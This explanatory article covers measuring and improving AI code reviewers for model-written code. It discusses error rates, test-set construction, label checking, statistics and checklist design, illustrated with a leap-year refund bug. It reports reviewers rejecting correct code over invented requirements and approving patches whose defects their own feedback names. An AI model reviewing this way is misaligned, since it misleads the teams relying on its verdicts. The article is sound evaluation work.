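# Checklist, chain-of-thought and voting reviewers for catching subtle bugs in model-written code

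## What an AI code reviewer decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer compares the change with a requirement, a plain-language statement of what the program should do, which is often a bug report or a feature request. Programmers also call the change a patch, or a pull request once the author has asked to merge it, and they usually read it as a diff, a listing of the lines it adds and removes. After comparing the two, the reviewer gives a verdict. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes how, in a human team, a second engineer decides whether to ship the change as it is, edit it lightly or reject it. An AI code reviewer is a language model, with its prompt and any tools it can use, that does this job and usually returns one of two verdicts, approve or reject. A run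 is one complete review of one change.

Studies differ widely in what they let the reviewer see. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a function's description and code, and asked whether the code met the description. The models could not execute anything. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) built something closer to a working gate, an automatic step that can block a change. Their reviewers, three Claude models, received the text of an issue from Django (a Python framework for building websites) and a copy of the whole repository with the patch applied. They could open files, run commands and write their own tests, but they did not see the official fix or the tests that later scored the patch. The prompt told them to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. They could mention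 style, security or speed in their feedback, but a pass does not mean the code is tidy or secure.

Models review model-written code because people cannot keep up with its volume. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, November 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure warrants some caution. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

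### A refund function

Suppose an insurer sells one-year policies that customers may cancel at any time. The requirement says to refund the premium in proportion to the days left, using the actual length of the policy year. A correct function needs one line of arithmetic:

```python
def refund(premium, start, end, cancel_date):
    return premium * (end - cancel_date).days / (end - start).days
```

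Here `end` is the day the next policy year would begin. If a policy with a $732 premium starts on 1 January 2028 and the customer cancels on 1 July, 184 of its 366 days are left, and the function returns $368.00.

The version with the obvious bug subtracts the dates in the wrong order, `(cancel_date - end).days`, and returns -$368.00, which means the customer would owe the insurer money for canceling. A careful reading or almost any test of the function exposes it.

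The version with the subtle bug always divides by 365. It is correct for a policy covering 2027, but for 2028, a leap year, it refunds $369.01 instead of $368.00. A customer who cancels on the first day gets back $734.01 on a policy that cost $732.

This version fails when 29 February falls inside the policy period, so saying that it fails "only in leap years" is slightly imprecise. Microsoft Azure's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016) warns about this trap. A policy running from 1 July 2027 to 1 July 2028 has 366 days, although it starts in an ordinary year, while a one-year policy starting on 1 July 2028, in a leap year, has 365. A repair that checks whether the starting year is a leap year would therefore also be wrong, though it would look more careful than the original.

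The example is invented, but the fault is familiar. GitHub's *Arithmetic operation assumes 365 days per year* documents an automated rule that warns about this assumption in C++ code. Such faults can also outlast ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug usually lasts days, weeks or perhaps months, according to Code of Matt's *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug*, whereas a leap-year bug can pass testing on any day but 29 February. Leap-year bugs can also do far more damage than the one in the example. Microsoft Azure's post describes one that shut down control systems at aluminum smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania at the end of 1996, at a cost of millions of dollars in equipment.

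### Two errors with too many names

A false approval occurs when the reviewer accepts wrong code, such as the version that divides by 365. The false approval rate is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer accepts. A false rejection occurs when the reviewer rejects correct code, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct changes that it rejects. For example, the reviewer might reject the correct refund function for failing to handle policies of zero length, which the requirement doesn't mention. Jin and Chen classified the explanations behind 4,190 false rejections and found that 14.1% were based on an invented requirement like this one.

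Either rate alone is a poor measure of a reviewer, because the two have different denominators. A reviewer that rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a similar case. When shown a patch with a packet of warning signals, a small Llama model correctly rejected a wrong patch, but it also rejected 75.5% of the acceptable ones under the same conditions.

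Papers use different names for the two errors, and sometimes the same name for different errors. Jin and Chen treat "the code is correct" as the positive answer, so their false positive is an approval of buggy code and their false negative is a rejection of correct code. Shen and colleagues call these errors false success and false alarm. In *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the positive answer is "there is a defect here", so a false positive is a reported defect that does not exist, which is close to Jin and Chen's false negative. *CIVER* also judges single review comments, while the other two papers judge verdicts on whole pieces of code. A "low false positive rate" can therefore mean that few buggy patches are approved or that few reported defects are spurious, and readers have to check which is meant before comparing numbers.

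A review's comments can also contradict its verdict. Shen and colleagues looked at 290 reviews that had approved a wrong patch. In 111 of them, the feedback named the defect that the scoring test checks, but the reviewer approved the patch anyway. Language models classified these reviews, and no person validated the classifications. Such a review still counts as a false approval, since the patch goes through. A reviewer can also write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the comments of Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful 78.0% of the time, but the tool detected 8.1% of the known defects.

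The two verdict studies disagree on whether reviewers are more likely to approve wrong code or reject correct code. Across the nine combinations of model and effort setting that Shen and colleagues tried, the reviewer approved between 45% and 78% of wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of correct ones. Jin and Chen found the opposite. With their simplest prompt on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, GPT-4o approved 3.7% of the buggy functions and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. The studies used different models and only one let the reviewer run code, so no single cause explains the gap. The defects also differed greatly. Jin and Chen paired short functions with versions containing known faults, while every wrong patch in Shen and colleagues' Django study had already passed the benchmark's own tests. A false approval rate depends on the defects as well as the reviewer, so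 a rate measured on one set of defects is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### What makes a defect subtle

A defect is obvious if nearly every run of the reviewer finds it from the code alone, and subtle if most single runs miss it, often because exposing it takes a rare input or knowledge from outside the change. People use at least three tests of subtlety, which identify different bugs as subtle.

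One criterion is whether the existing tests miss the defect. A change that passes them but fails stronger ones is a plausible-but-wrong patch, and such patches are common. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. Some of the new tests may require more than the issue does, which is a problem for whoever labels the code.

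Another test of subtlety is whether most single runs miss the defect. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that ten identical runs of a model-based security scan together flagged 243 distinct places in the code. Of these, 56 turned up in every run and 55 in just one. Some of the flagged places may be mistakes, so the figures measure how much the results vary between runs, not how many subtle bugs there are.

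The remaining test is whether a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the change. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), reviewers given poorly matched context from the rest of the repository reliably caught only what the diff showed, such as spelling errors and style violations. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a reviewer with only the diff often misses how a change interacts with the code it depends on.

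These tests can disagree. If nobody has written a test for refunds, the version with the reversed dates passes the existing tests, but nearly every review run will still find the bug. If the refund function instead returns dollars while the rest of the insurer's system counts in cents, a reviewer that sees only the diff cannot detect the mismatch, but an existing test of the monthly accounts might fail at once.

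A real Django patch, django-11905, shows a third combination. Its guard checks whether a value is in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the guard lets 1 through. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* gave the small Llama model the issue and the diff and took five votes, all of which accepted the patch. The paper calls the defect invisible without executing the code. That seems a little strong, since a reader who remembers this quirk of Python could spot it in the diff. Either way, finding the defect requires no knowledge of the rest of the repository.

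The 365-day version passes any set of tests that never crosses 29 February. A reviewer that can read the requirement needs no outside knowledge to catch the bug, and a strong current model may well catch it, because the requirement explicitly mentions the length of the year. If the requirement is in a policy document that the reviewer never receives, the bug is much harder to catch.

The definition by runs is the most useful of the three for measuring reviewers, since it refers directly to what reviewers catch. Its weakness is that a defect can be subtle for one model and obvious to another. It is unclear how much this matters, but the Django study gives some reassurance because the patch under review explained far more of the variation in catches than the choice of model and effort setting did (.56 against .05, where 1 would be all of it). All three models came from one family, so the gap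 might be smaller in a more varied group.

### Three ways to make a reviewer more careful

A checklist reviewer must answer a fixed list of questions about the code, such as whether any date arithmetic assumes a 365-day year. The list should direct the model to problems it would otherwise miss. For this reason, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) puts a list of issue types in the prompt and has the model check the diff against each one.

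A chain-of-thought reviewer writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. For example, it might work through the refund for a policy that includes 29 February. Jin and Chen, drawing on earlier work, say this should help because the model has to go through both the requirement and the logic of the code before it commits to an answer.

A voting reviewer checks the same change in several runs and uses a counting rule to combine their verdicts into one. If different runs miss different things, one run can catch what another lets through. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends requiring consensus among several independent reviewers because a single model may silently approve a change that a human would express doubts about.

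### How much wrong code still gets through

Someone who relies on a reviewer mostly wants to know how many of the approved changes are wrong. The two error rates do not answer that without a third number, the base rate, which is the share of incoming changes that are wrong to begin with. Write *w* for the base rate, *a* for the false approval rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then

share of approved changes that are wrong = *w* × *a* / (*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*))

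The numerator is the wrong code that the reviewer approves. The denominator adds the correct code that it approves.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 changes are wrong, close to the share that Yu and colleagues found among passing patches, and a reviewer has a false approval rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5%. The reviewer approves 100 of the 200 wrong changes and 760 of the 800 correct ones, and wrongly rejects the other 40. Of the 860 approved changes, 11.6% are wrong, compared with 20% without review, even though the reviewer misses half of the wrong code.

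The same two error rates give quite different results at other base rates:

| Incoming changes that are wrong | Approved changes that are wrong | Rejected changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 9.1% |

If 5% of changes contain a bug, about two in three rejections are mistaken, even though the reviewer rejects only one in twenty correct changes. Developers who see mostly unfounded rejections may stop reading them. How much harm each kind of error does depends on the team.

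Halving the false approval rate reduces the share of approved changes that are wrong more than halving the false rejection rate does. When 20% of changes are wrong, halving the false approval rate to 25% lowers that share from 11.6% to 6.2%. Halving the false rejection rate to 2.5% lowers it only to 11.4%, though the reviewer also approves 20 more correct changes. A reviewer that approved half of all changes at random would leave the share at 20%, because it would reject correct and wrong changes at the same rate.

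Shen and colleagues calculated this with measured rates. By their count, stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark, so 83.3% are correct without any reviewer. Of the patches Claude Opus 5.5 would approve at its default effort setting, 90.9% would be correct. If half the incoming patches were wrong, that figure would be 66.6%. These results assume that the reviewer's error rates stay the same when the share of wrong patches changes, which is doubtful in practice. If a team's tests already catch the obvious defects, the bugs that reach the reviewer are harder to spot, so a false approval rate measured on easy bugs will be too low.

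## Building a test set that reveals false approvals

To measure a reviewer's false approval rate, a team needs programs that it knows are wrong and that resemble the ones the reviewer will face. Each program in the test set is therefore labeled correct or wrong. People obtain wrong programs in four main ways: they insert bugs by hand, alter correct solutions automatically, collect mistakes that models made without being asked to, or strengthen a benchmark's tests and keep the patches that passed the old tests but fail the new ones. Each method leaves out some kinds of bug.

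### Bugs that people insert, and bugs that people notice

OpenAI used the first approach on a large scale for CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT's answers, then explained each bug in writing as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, a function that should return several separate lists returns the same list several times, so changing one changes them all.

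The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. Many bugs that most single runs would find can still pass this filter. If a critic catches a bug in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will miss at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The filter also biases the test set against the critic used for filtering, because it selects bugs that critic missed at least once.

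When bugs are inserted deliberately, everyone knows what the reviewer should have found. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique named the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The main drawback, which McAleese and colleagues list among the limits of their evaluation, is that bugs inserted by contractors differ from the mistakes models make.

For comparison, they collected natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data, using answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These were real model errors, but a person had already noticed them all. They were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to catch. A set collected this way leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, which a careful reviewer is supposed to catch.

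Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The paper plots the catch rates but gives no exact figures. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the library the code used. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time, but that figure does not measure how many bugs each caught.

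Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it contained at least one "fake problem", and answered a separate question about nitpicks. The resulting rate is the share of critiques with invented problems, so a critique with five invented bugs counts the same as a critique with one. Both models invented problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments fell between the models and people working alone. Critiques that made more claims were also more likely to catch the real bug, so ranking reviewers by catch rate alone favors those that make more claims. The study cannot provide a false approval rate or a false rejection rate, because CriticGPT gave no accept-or-reject verdict and both evaluation sets consisted of code with known bugs.

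CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It read short snippets and could not search a repository, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it was unsuitable for deployment in practice. By December 2025, OpenAI was using a reviewer trained as part of its Codex coding models, which could search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI tested that reviewer on problems in its own codebase that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, which is a good reason to include model-written code in a test set. Like the test on CriticGPT's natural bugs, though, this test cannot show whether the reviewer is right when it reports a problem that nobody had noticed before.

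### Altered copies of correct solutions

A program can also produce wrong code by making small changes to a correct solution, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. These altered copies, called mutants, are easy to generate, and each comes with a correct original, but simple substitutions tend to produce obvious bugs.

Language models can write subtler bugs. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for mutants of official fixes that would still pass the existing tests. One fix was to a reader for astronomy data files, in which "NO" marks a missing value. The official fix accepts "NO" in any capitalization. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the existing tests didn't include.

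Some mutants are actually correct. For a fix to the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 wrote that it had deliberately broken the rule for drawing grid lines, but its code differed from the official fix only in a missing comment. A team that trusted this explanation would label correct code as wrong and then count a reviewer's correct approval as a false one. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each mutant behaved like the original. On a random sample of 100 mutants, the vote matched a human's judgment 98% of the time.

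### Patches that pass weak tests

For most teams, the most useful wrong programs are patches that a coding agent wrote while trying to solve a real task and that passed the available tests. SWE-bench Verified has many of these because its tests come from the developers' own changes and check one particular fix. One Django issue involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

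SWE-ABS, the method that Yu and colleagues built, finds such patches by adding tests in several steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases.
2. GPT-5 looks for new tests that depend on details of the official fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them more generally.
3. A program works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.
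4. GPT-5 writes mutants of the official fix. If a wrong mutant passes every test, GPT-5 adds a test that it fails. If a mutant that behaves like the official fix fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

Running more lines of code helps less than one might expect, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes. After the third step, the tests exposed at least one bad patch for 198 of the 500 issues, up from 190. The mutants raised the number to 251.

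The top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard had produced 11,041 passing patches, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Only one had an off-by-one error, the kind of bug that simple mutation tools produce many of.

This source also has gaps. It contains no bugs that the original tests catch, and a patch that passes the stronger tests may still have a bug that neither set of tests catches.

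### When the label is wrong

SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, so the tests may require behavior that the issue didn't specify. In one case, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of value. The official fix also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters, and a generated test required every patch to stay within that limit. A patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

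Yu and colleagues checked all 500 issues by hand, found tests of this kind in 53, and corrected those tests. The 19.78% figure reflects these corrections. Without those 53 issues, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041, so these issues do not account for most of the result.

Other evidence also suggests that a patch isn't necessarily wrong because it behaves differently from the official fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated tests that pass on one patch and fail on another. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches from three coding agents behaved differently from the official fix. But when the researchers inspected 77 of those patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. Issue descriptions are often vague enough to allow more than one behavior.

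They also caught bad patches by running all of the developers' tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix, and running the rest rejected another 7.8% of the passing patches, on average. A team building its own set should start with this simpler check, since it requires no generated tests.

Some doubtful labels remained even after Yu and colleagues' corrections. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of all 90 patches in their study and changed 11. They changed eight from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the issue did not specify and one because the test itself was broken. They changed the other three from correct to wrong because each patch mishandled an input that no test covered.

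A recheck of the test set's labels has to cover every label, under rules that the team writes down before it recalculates any scores. Rechecking only the labels that the reviewer disputes, which statisticians call discrepant analysis, saves time but makes the reviewer look better than it is. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 of 50 programs labeled "wrong", a false approval rate of 40%. A recheck of those 20 finds that 4 are actually correct, so the rate drops to 16 of 46 (35%). But suppose the reviewer also approved 4 programs that are labeled "correct" and are actually wrong. Nobody rechecks them because the label and the verdict agree. Counting them would bring the rate back to 20 of 50.

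Some labels stay debatable even then. After the Django study, a language model judged whether each issue really required the behavior that the failing test checked. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. Claude Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort approved 25 of all 55 wrong patches (45%), and 8 of the 23 that remain when those 32 are excluded (35%). The only judge was the model under review, so neither figure is clearly right. The gap between them is as large as many of the improvements people hope to get from a better prompt.

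Test-set builders can guard against mislabelling by recording, for every wrong program, an input, the correct result, and the words in the requirement that imply that result. For the refund function that divides by 365, the input is a $732 policy for 2028 that the customer cancels on 1 July, the correct result is $368.00, and the words are "using the actual length of the policy year". If nobody can find such words, the program should not have a "wrong" label.

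### A correct program for every wrong one

Each wrong program should be paired with a correct one written for the same requirement. Without correct programs, a reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Adding correct programs from unrelated tasks fixes this, but a reviewer could still appear to find bugs by rejecting long programs or programs that handle dates. If the set includes both versions of the refund function, a reviewer that rejects all date arithmetic will reject the correct version too, which raises its false rejection rate.

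The two versions in each pair should also look alike, because someone who inserts a bug may leave traces, such as a comment that no longer fits the code. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, and this was difficult for small models.

The official fix could serve as the correct partner, but on a public benchmark the reviewer may have memorized it. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of an issue and asked it to write the official fix. For 38 of 67 issues, it reproduced every changed line that was not already in the issue text. A different agent's patch that passes the stronger tests is a safer partner. Private code that the model was not trained on is better still, if the team has any with reliable labels.

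### Separating obvious bugs from subtle ones

A single false approval rate can hide what a new method does to subtle bugs. Suppose a test set has 70 obvious bugs and 30 subtle ones, and a team adds a checklist to its reviewer:

| Wrong programs approved | Obvious bugs (70) | Subtle bugs (30) | All bugs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checklist | 7 (10%) | 24 (80%) | 31 (31%) |
| With the checklist | 1 (1%) | 24 (80%) | 25 (25%) |

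The overall rate falls by six points, but the checklist does not help with the bugs the team most wanted to catch. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can easily happen in a real test because obvious bugs are easier to collect and so tend to make up most of the set.

To sort the bugs, the team can run a plain reviewer, with no checklist or other aid, perhaps ten times on each wrong program. The share of runs that reject the program is its single-run detection rate. Bugs with a high rate count as obvious, those with a low rate count as subtle, and the rest form a middle group.

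The runs used to sort the bugs should not also serve as the baseline for comparison. If a reviewer catches a bug half the time, ten runs will catch it three times or fewer about 17% of the time, so some bugs end up in the subtle group only through bad luck. Fresh runs will catch those bugs more often, which will make any new method seem to have helped. The team should therefore run the plain reviewer again after sorting and compare the new method with those later runs.

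### Keeping the checklist away from the test bugs

Whoever writes the checklist needs to work from different bugs than those in the test. Someone who has just seen the refund bug will add a question about 365-day years, and the reviewer will then catch that bug. This shows that the reviewer can follow a hint, but not whether the checklist will help with next month's bugs, which may involve currencies or time zones.

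Splitting the programs at random is not enough to prevent this. The 25 Django patches without the password conversion all contain the same mistake, and a random split would probably put some on each side. All patches for one issue should stay on the same side, and so should bugs that the same checklist question would expose. Twenty-five copies of one mistake also provide much less evidence about a reviewer than 25 different mistakes, so Shen and colleagues took at most one wrong and one correct patch from each issue, and limited how many patches could come from any one agent.

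Training a reviewer on one kind of bug carries a similar risk. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned not to mention many types of error that were rarer in that training data. A checklist might narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way, so the test set should include bugs that no checklist question covers.

### How many wrong programs are enough

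Test sets of this kind are often small, and small sets give imprecise rates. If a reviewer approves 25 of 55 wrong patches, its measured false approval rate is 45%. With a different 55 patches of the same kind, the count might have been 20 or 30. A rough 95% interval for the true rate is

*p* ± 2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of wrong programs. For 25 of 55 this gives 32% to 59%. A more accurate formula, the Wilson interval, gives 33% to 58%. If a team repeated the whole exercise many times with new patches, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The true rate could thus plausibly be one in three or well over half.

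Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many programs. With 100 approvals among 220 wrong patches, the rate is still 45% and the interval is 39% to 52%. The width depends on the number of wrong programs in the group being measured, so the 30 subtle bugs in the table above would give a wide interval even though the whole set has 100.

When a reviewer approves none of the wrong programs, the rough formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the team knew the rate exactly. It is better to calculate the chance of that result directly. If the true false approval rate were 10%, the chance of no approvals among 30 wrong programs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so this result still allows a true rate near 10%. With no approvals, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of wrong programs. A team that wants to show a rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 wrong programs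 and no approvals.

### Comparing two reviewers on the same programs

A team usually wants to know whether one reviewer is better than another. If both review the same programs, this takes fewer programs than measuring either one's false approval rate precisely. In the Django study, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low reasoning effort and 25 at high effort. The separate intervals, 54% to 78% and 33% to 58%, overlap, so the difference might seem to be luck.

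The McNemar test, published in 1947, can be used here because both settings reviewed the same patches. They gave the same verdict on 41 patches, which therefore cannot show which setting is better. Of the other 14, high effort alone rejected 13 and low effort alone rejected 1. If the setting made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 13 heads in 14 coin tosses is 15 in 16,384, or about 0.0009, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

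The test depends on the number of disagreements rather than the size of the set. If two reviewers disagree on four wrong programs and all four favor the first, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%. With five disagreements it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Two similar reviewers may therefore need a large test set before they disagree often enough to compare.

The team should run the same comparison on the correct programs. If a checklist leads the reviewer to reject 13 more wrong programs but also 13 more correct ones, it may only have made the reviewer stricter.

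## Writing a checklist and what it changes

A checklist turns mistakes a team has already seen into questions the reviewer must answer about each new change. The reviewer should then catch more defects of the listed types. It may do no better on other defects, and may do worse if it answers the questions instead of looking for other problems. There is fairly good evidence that checklists improve detection of listed defects, though much of it comes from outside code review. The idea that a checklist narrows a model's attention is still mostly a guess.

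### From past defects to questions

A team can build a checklist from defects that reached users or nearly did. It can find them in the bug tracker, in changes it had to undo, and in wrong programs it has kept out of its test set. One question is enough for defects with the same cause, such as a refund and an interest calculation that both assume a 365-day year. If an ordinary program can find the fault, as GitHub's C++ rule does for the 365-day assumption, the team can run that program and use the question for a different fault.

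Each checklist question must be answerable from the code and the requirement. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an item from an earlier study of design reviews, "Are there any redundant classes?", which an experienced engineer could answer. A model will answer it too, but may have to invent its own standard of redundancy. A search of the repository can usually answer a narrower question, such as "Does the change add a class that no other code uses?"

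Models also misjudge clear items. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an item required programmers to combine similar tests into parameterized ones, which run the same test on several inputs. GPT-5.4 saw some parameterized tests and passed the item, ignoring repetitive tests elsewhere. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

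To make such mistakes easier to spot, the reviewer should quote the line behind each defect it reports and give an input that produces a wrong result. This won't prevent every false rejection. Of the 27 rejections of correct Django patches that Shen and colleagues examined, 18 claimed a real defect that the official fix shares and 5 claimed a real defect outside the issue. Only one claimed a defect that does not occur. The reviewer should therefore also quote the words in the requirement that the result violates, as the test set's labels do.

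The team then sets a rule for turning the answers into a verdict, such as "reject if any item fails", and has an ordinary program apply it. Otherwise the reviewer may describe a defect and approve the change anyway. Claude Haiku 5.5 at high reasoning effort accepted 28 wrong Django patches, and in 16 of those reviews it named the defect. A fixed rule would have rejected these 16 patches if the defect had counted as a failed item. It would also have rejected correct patches whose reviews mentioned a harmless problem.

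A finished item might look like this:

> Does any calculation assume a fixed number of days in a month or year? If so, quote the line, give dates for which the result is wrong, and quote the words in the requirement that the result violates. Fail the item only if you can give all three.

### Two lists for the refund function

Suppose the reviewer of the refund function instead gets a generic list: does the code do what the requirement says, handle edge cases and check its inputs? With this list, the reviewer will catch the bug in the version that divides by 365 only if it considers 29 February. It might try cancellations on the first and last days of 2027, get the right refund both times, and conclude that the code handles edge cases.

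The checklist item about fixed numbers of days helps the reviewer find the division by 365. The reviewer can then try the $732 policy for 2028, find that a customer who cancels on the first day gets back $734.01, and quote "using the actual length of the policy year".

A specific question can still be badly worded. The table compares two questions about leap years on four versions of the function. The answers come from working through the code by hand.

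| Version | "Does the code account for leap years?" | "What does the code divide by for a policy from 1 July 2027 to 1 July 2028?" (should be 366) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, though it never mentions them | 366 |
| Always divides by 365 | No | 365 |
| Divides by 366 only if the starting year is a leap year | Apparently yes | 365 |
| Subtracts the dates in the wrong order | Yes | 366 |

A reviewer asked the general question about leap years might pass the bad repair, because it contains a leap-year check, and might fail the correct function, because it doesn't. The question with dates correctly distinguishes these two versions, but it doesn't expose the reversed subtraction.

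A current model may not need either question. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted nearly the same bug in a function that divides up an insurance premium. Claude found it in all five reviews, with no checklist and no statement of the correct rule. Zietsman attributes this to a hard-coded 365 being a familiar warning sign. A team should run its plain reviewer on the collected defects before writing questions, since a question about a defect the reviewer already catches can only add false rejections.

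### Bugs the model overlooks and rules it does not know

Zietsman's experiments help show where a checklist needs questions. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook boundary errors, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages and a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. Claude found all five bugs in every run.

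The second experiment, which included the insurance function, used code that was wrong only because it broke a professional convention. Claude found three of these bugs in every run and a fourth, in a calculation of how a new investment dilutes shareholders, in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points along a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the code correct.

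Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. The first time, each function's comment stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. A checklist item that states the convention should help in the same way, but Zietsman did not test this.

The third experiment gave five more bugs to a panel of four models. The table shows how many of five runs found each bug.

| What the function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
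|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. Asking it whether the code follows aviation rules would probably get the same wrong answer, so a useful checklist item has to give the numbers. The diagnosis function broke a published rule against using codes for external causes of injury as the main diagnosis. No model found this error in any of 20 runs, and adding different models does not help when none of them has learned the rule.

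Someone planted these fifteen bugs to test a hypothesis, so we can't infer much from the rates about how often such bugs occur in practice. Small clues also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused import from the code. The panel is also less varied than it looks, because Amazon Q runs on an Anthropic model.

In other cases a model has the knowledge and does not use it. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in production and then reviewed it, over 3,000 trials in total. They caught the critical failure about 13% of the time when asked for a general review, and every time when asked a pointed question about the conditions that cause it.

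One of the programs retries a failed request after one second, then two, then four. If a service goes down, all its clients wait for the same intervals, so they return in waves and may overload it again. The general review caught this between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients hit the service at once, every model explained the problem and suggested adding randomness to the waits. Another program runs scheduled tasks, which would run twice if two copies of the service were active. Four models never caught this in a general review, and the fifth caught it 8% of the time.

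This is one author's unreviewed test, and whoever wrote the pointed questions already knew what was wrong. A checklist written from the bugs in the test set has the same advantage. The questions also need to be tested on code that already has the fix. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that short questions about operating conditions (how many clients, copies or rows) are worth trying.

### What each question costs

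Every question is also a chance to reject correct code. Suppose that a reviewer rejects a change if any item fails, and that each of *k* items wrongly fails a share *f* of correct programs. If the items make their mistakes independently, then

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Items | *f* = 1% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |

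If each item on a 20-item checklist wrongly fails 1% of correct programs, the whole list rejects 18% of them. At 2% per item, it rejects 33%. To keep the list's false rejection rate at 5%, each item could wrongly fail only about one correct program in 400. Showing that a single item is that reliable would take over a thousand correct programs, so it is easier to measure the false rejection rate of the whole list.

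If several items tend to fail the same correct programs, the checklist's total false-alarm rate is lower, though never lower than that of its worst item. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that multiplying the items' pass rates predicted the whole list's pass rate to within 2 percentage points across 12 versions of their checklists.

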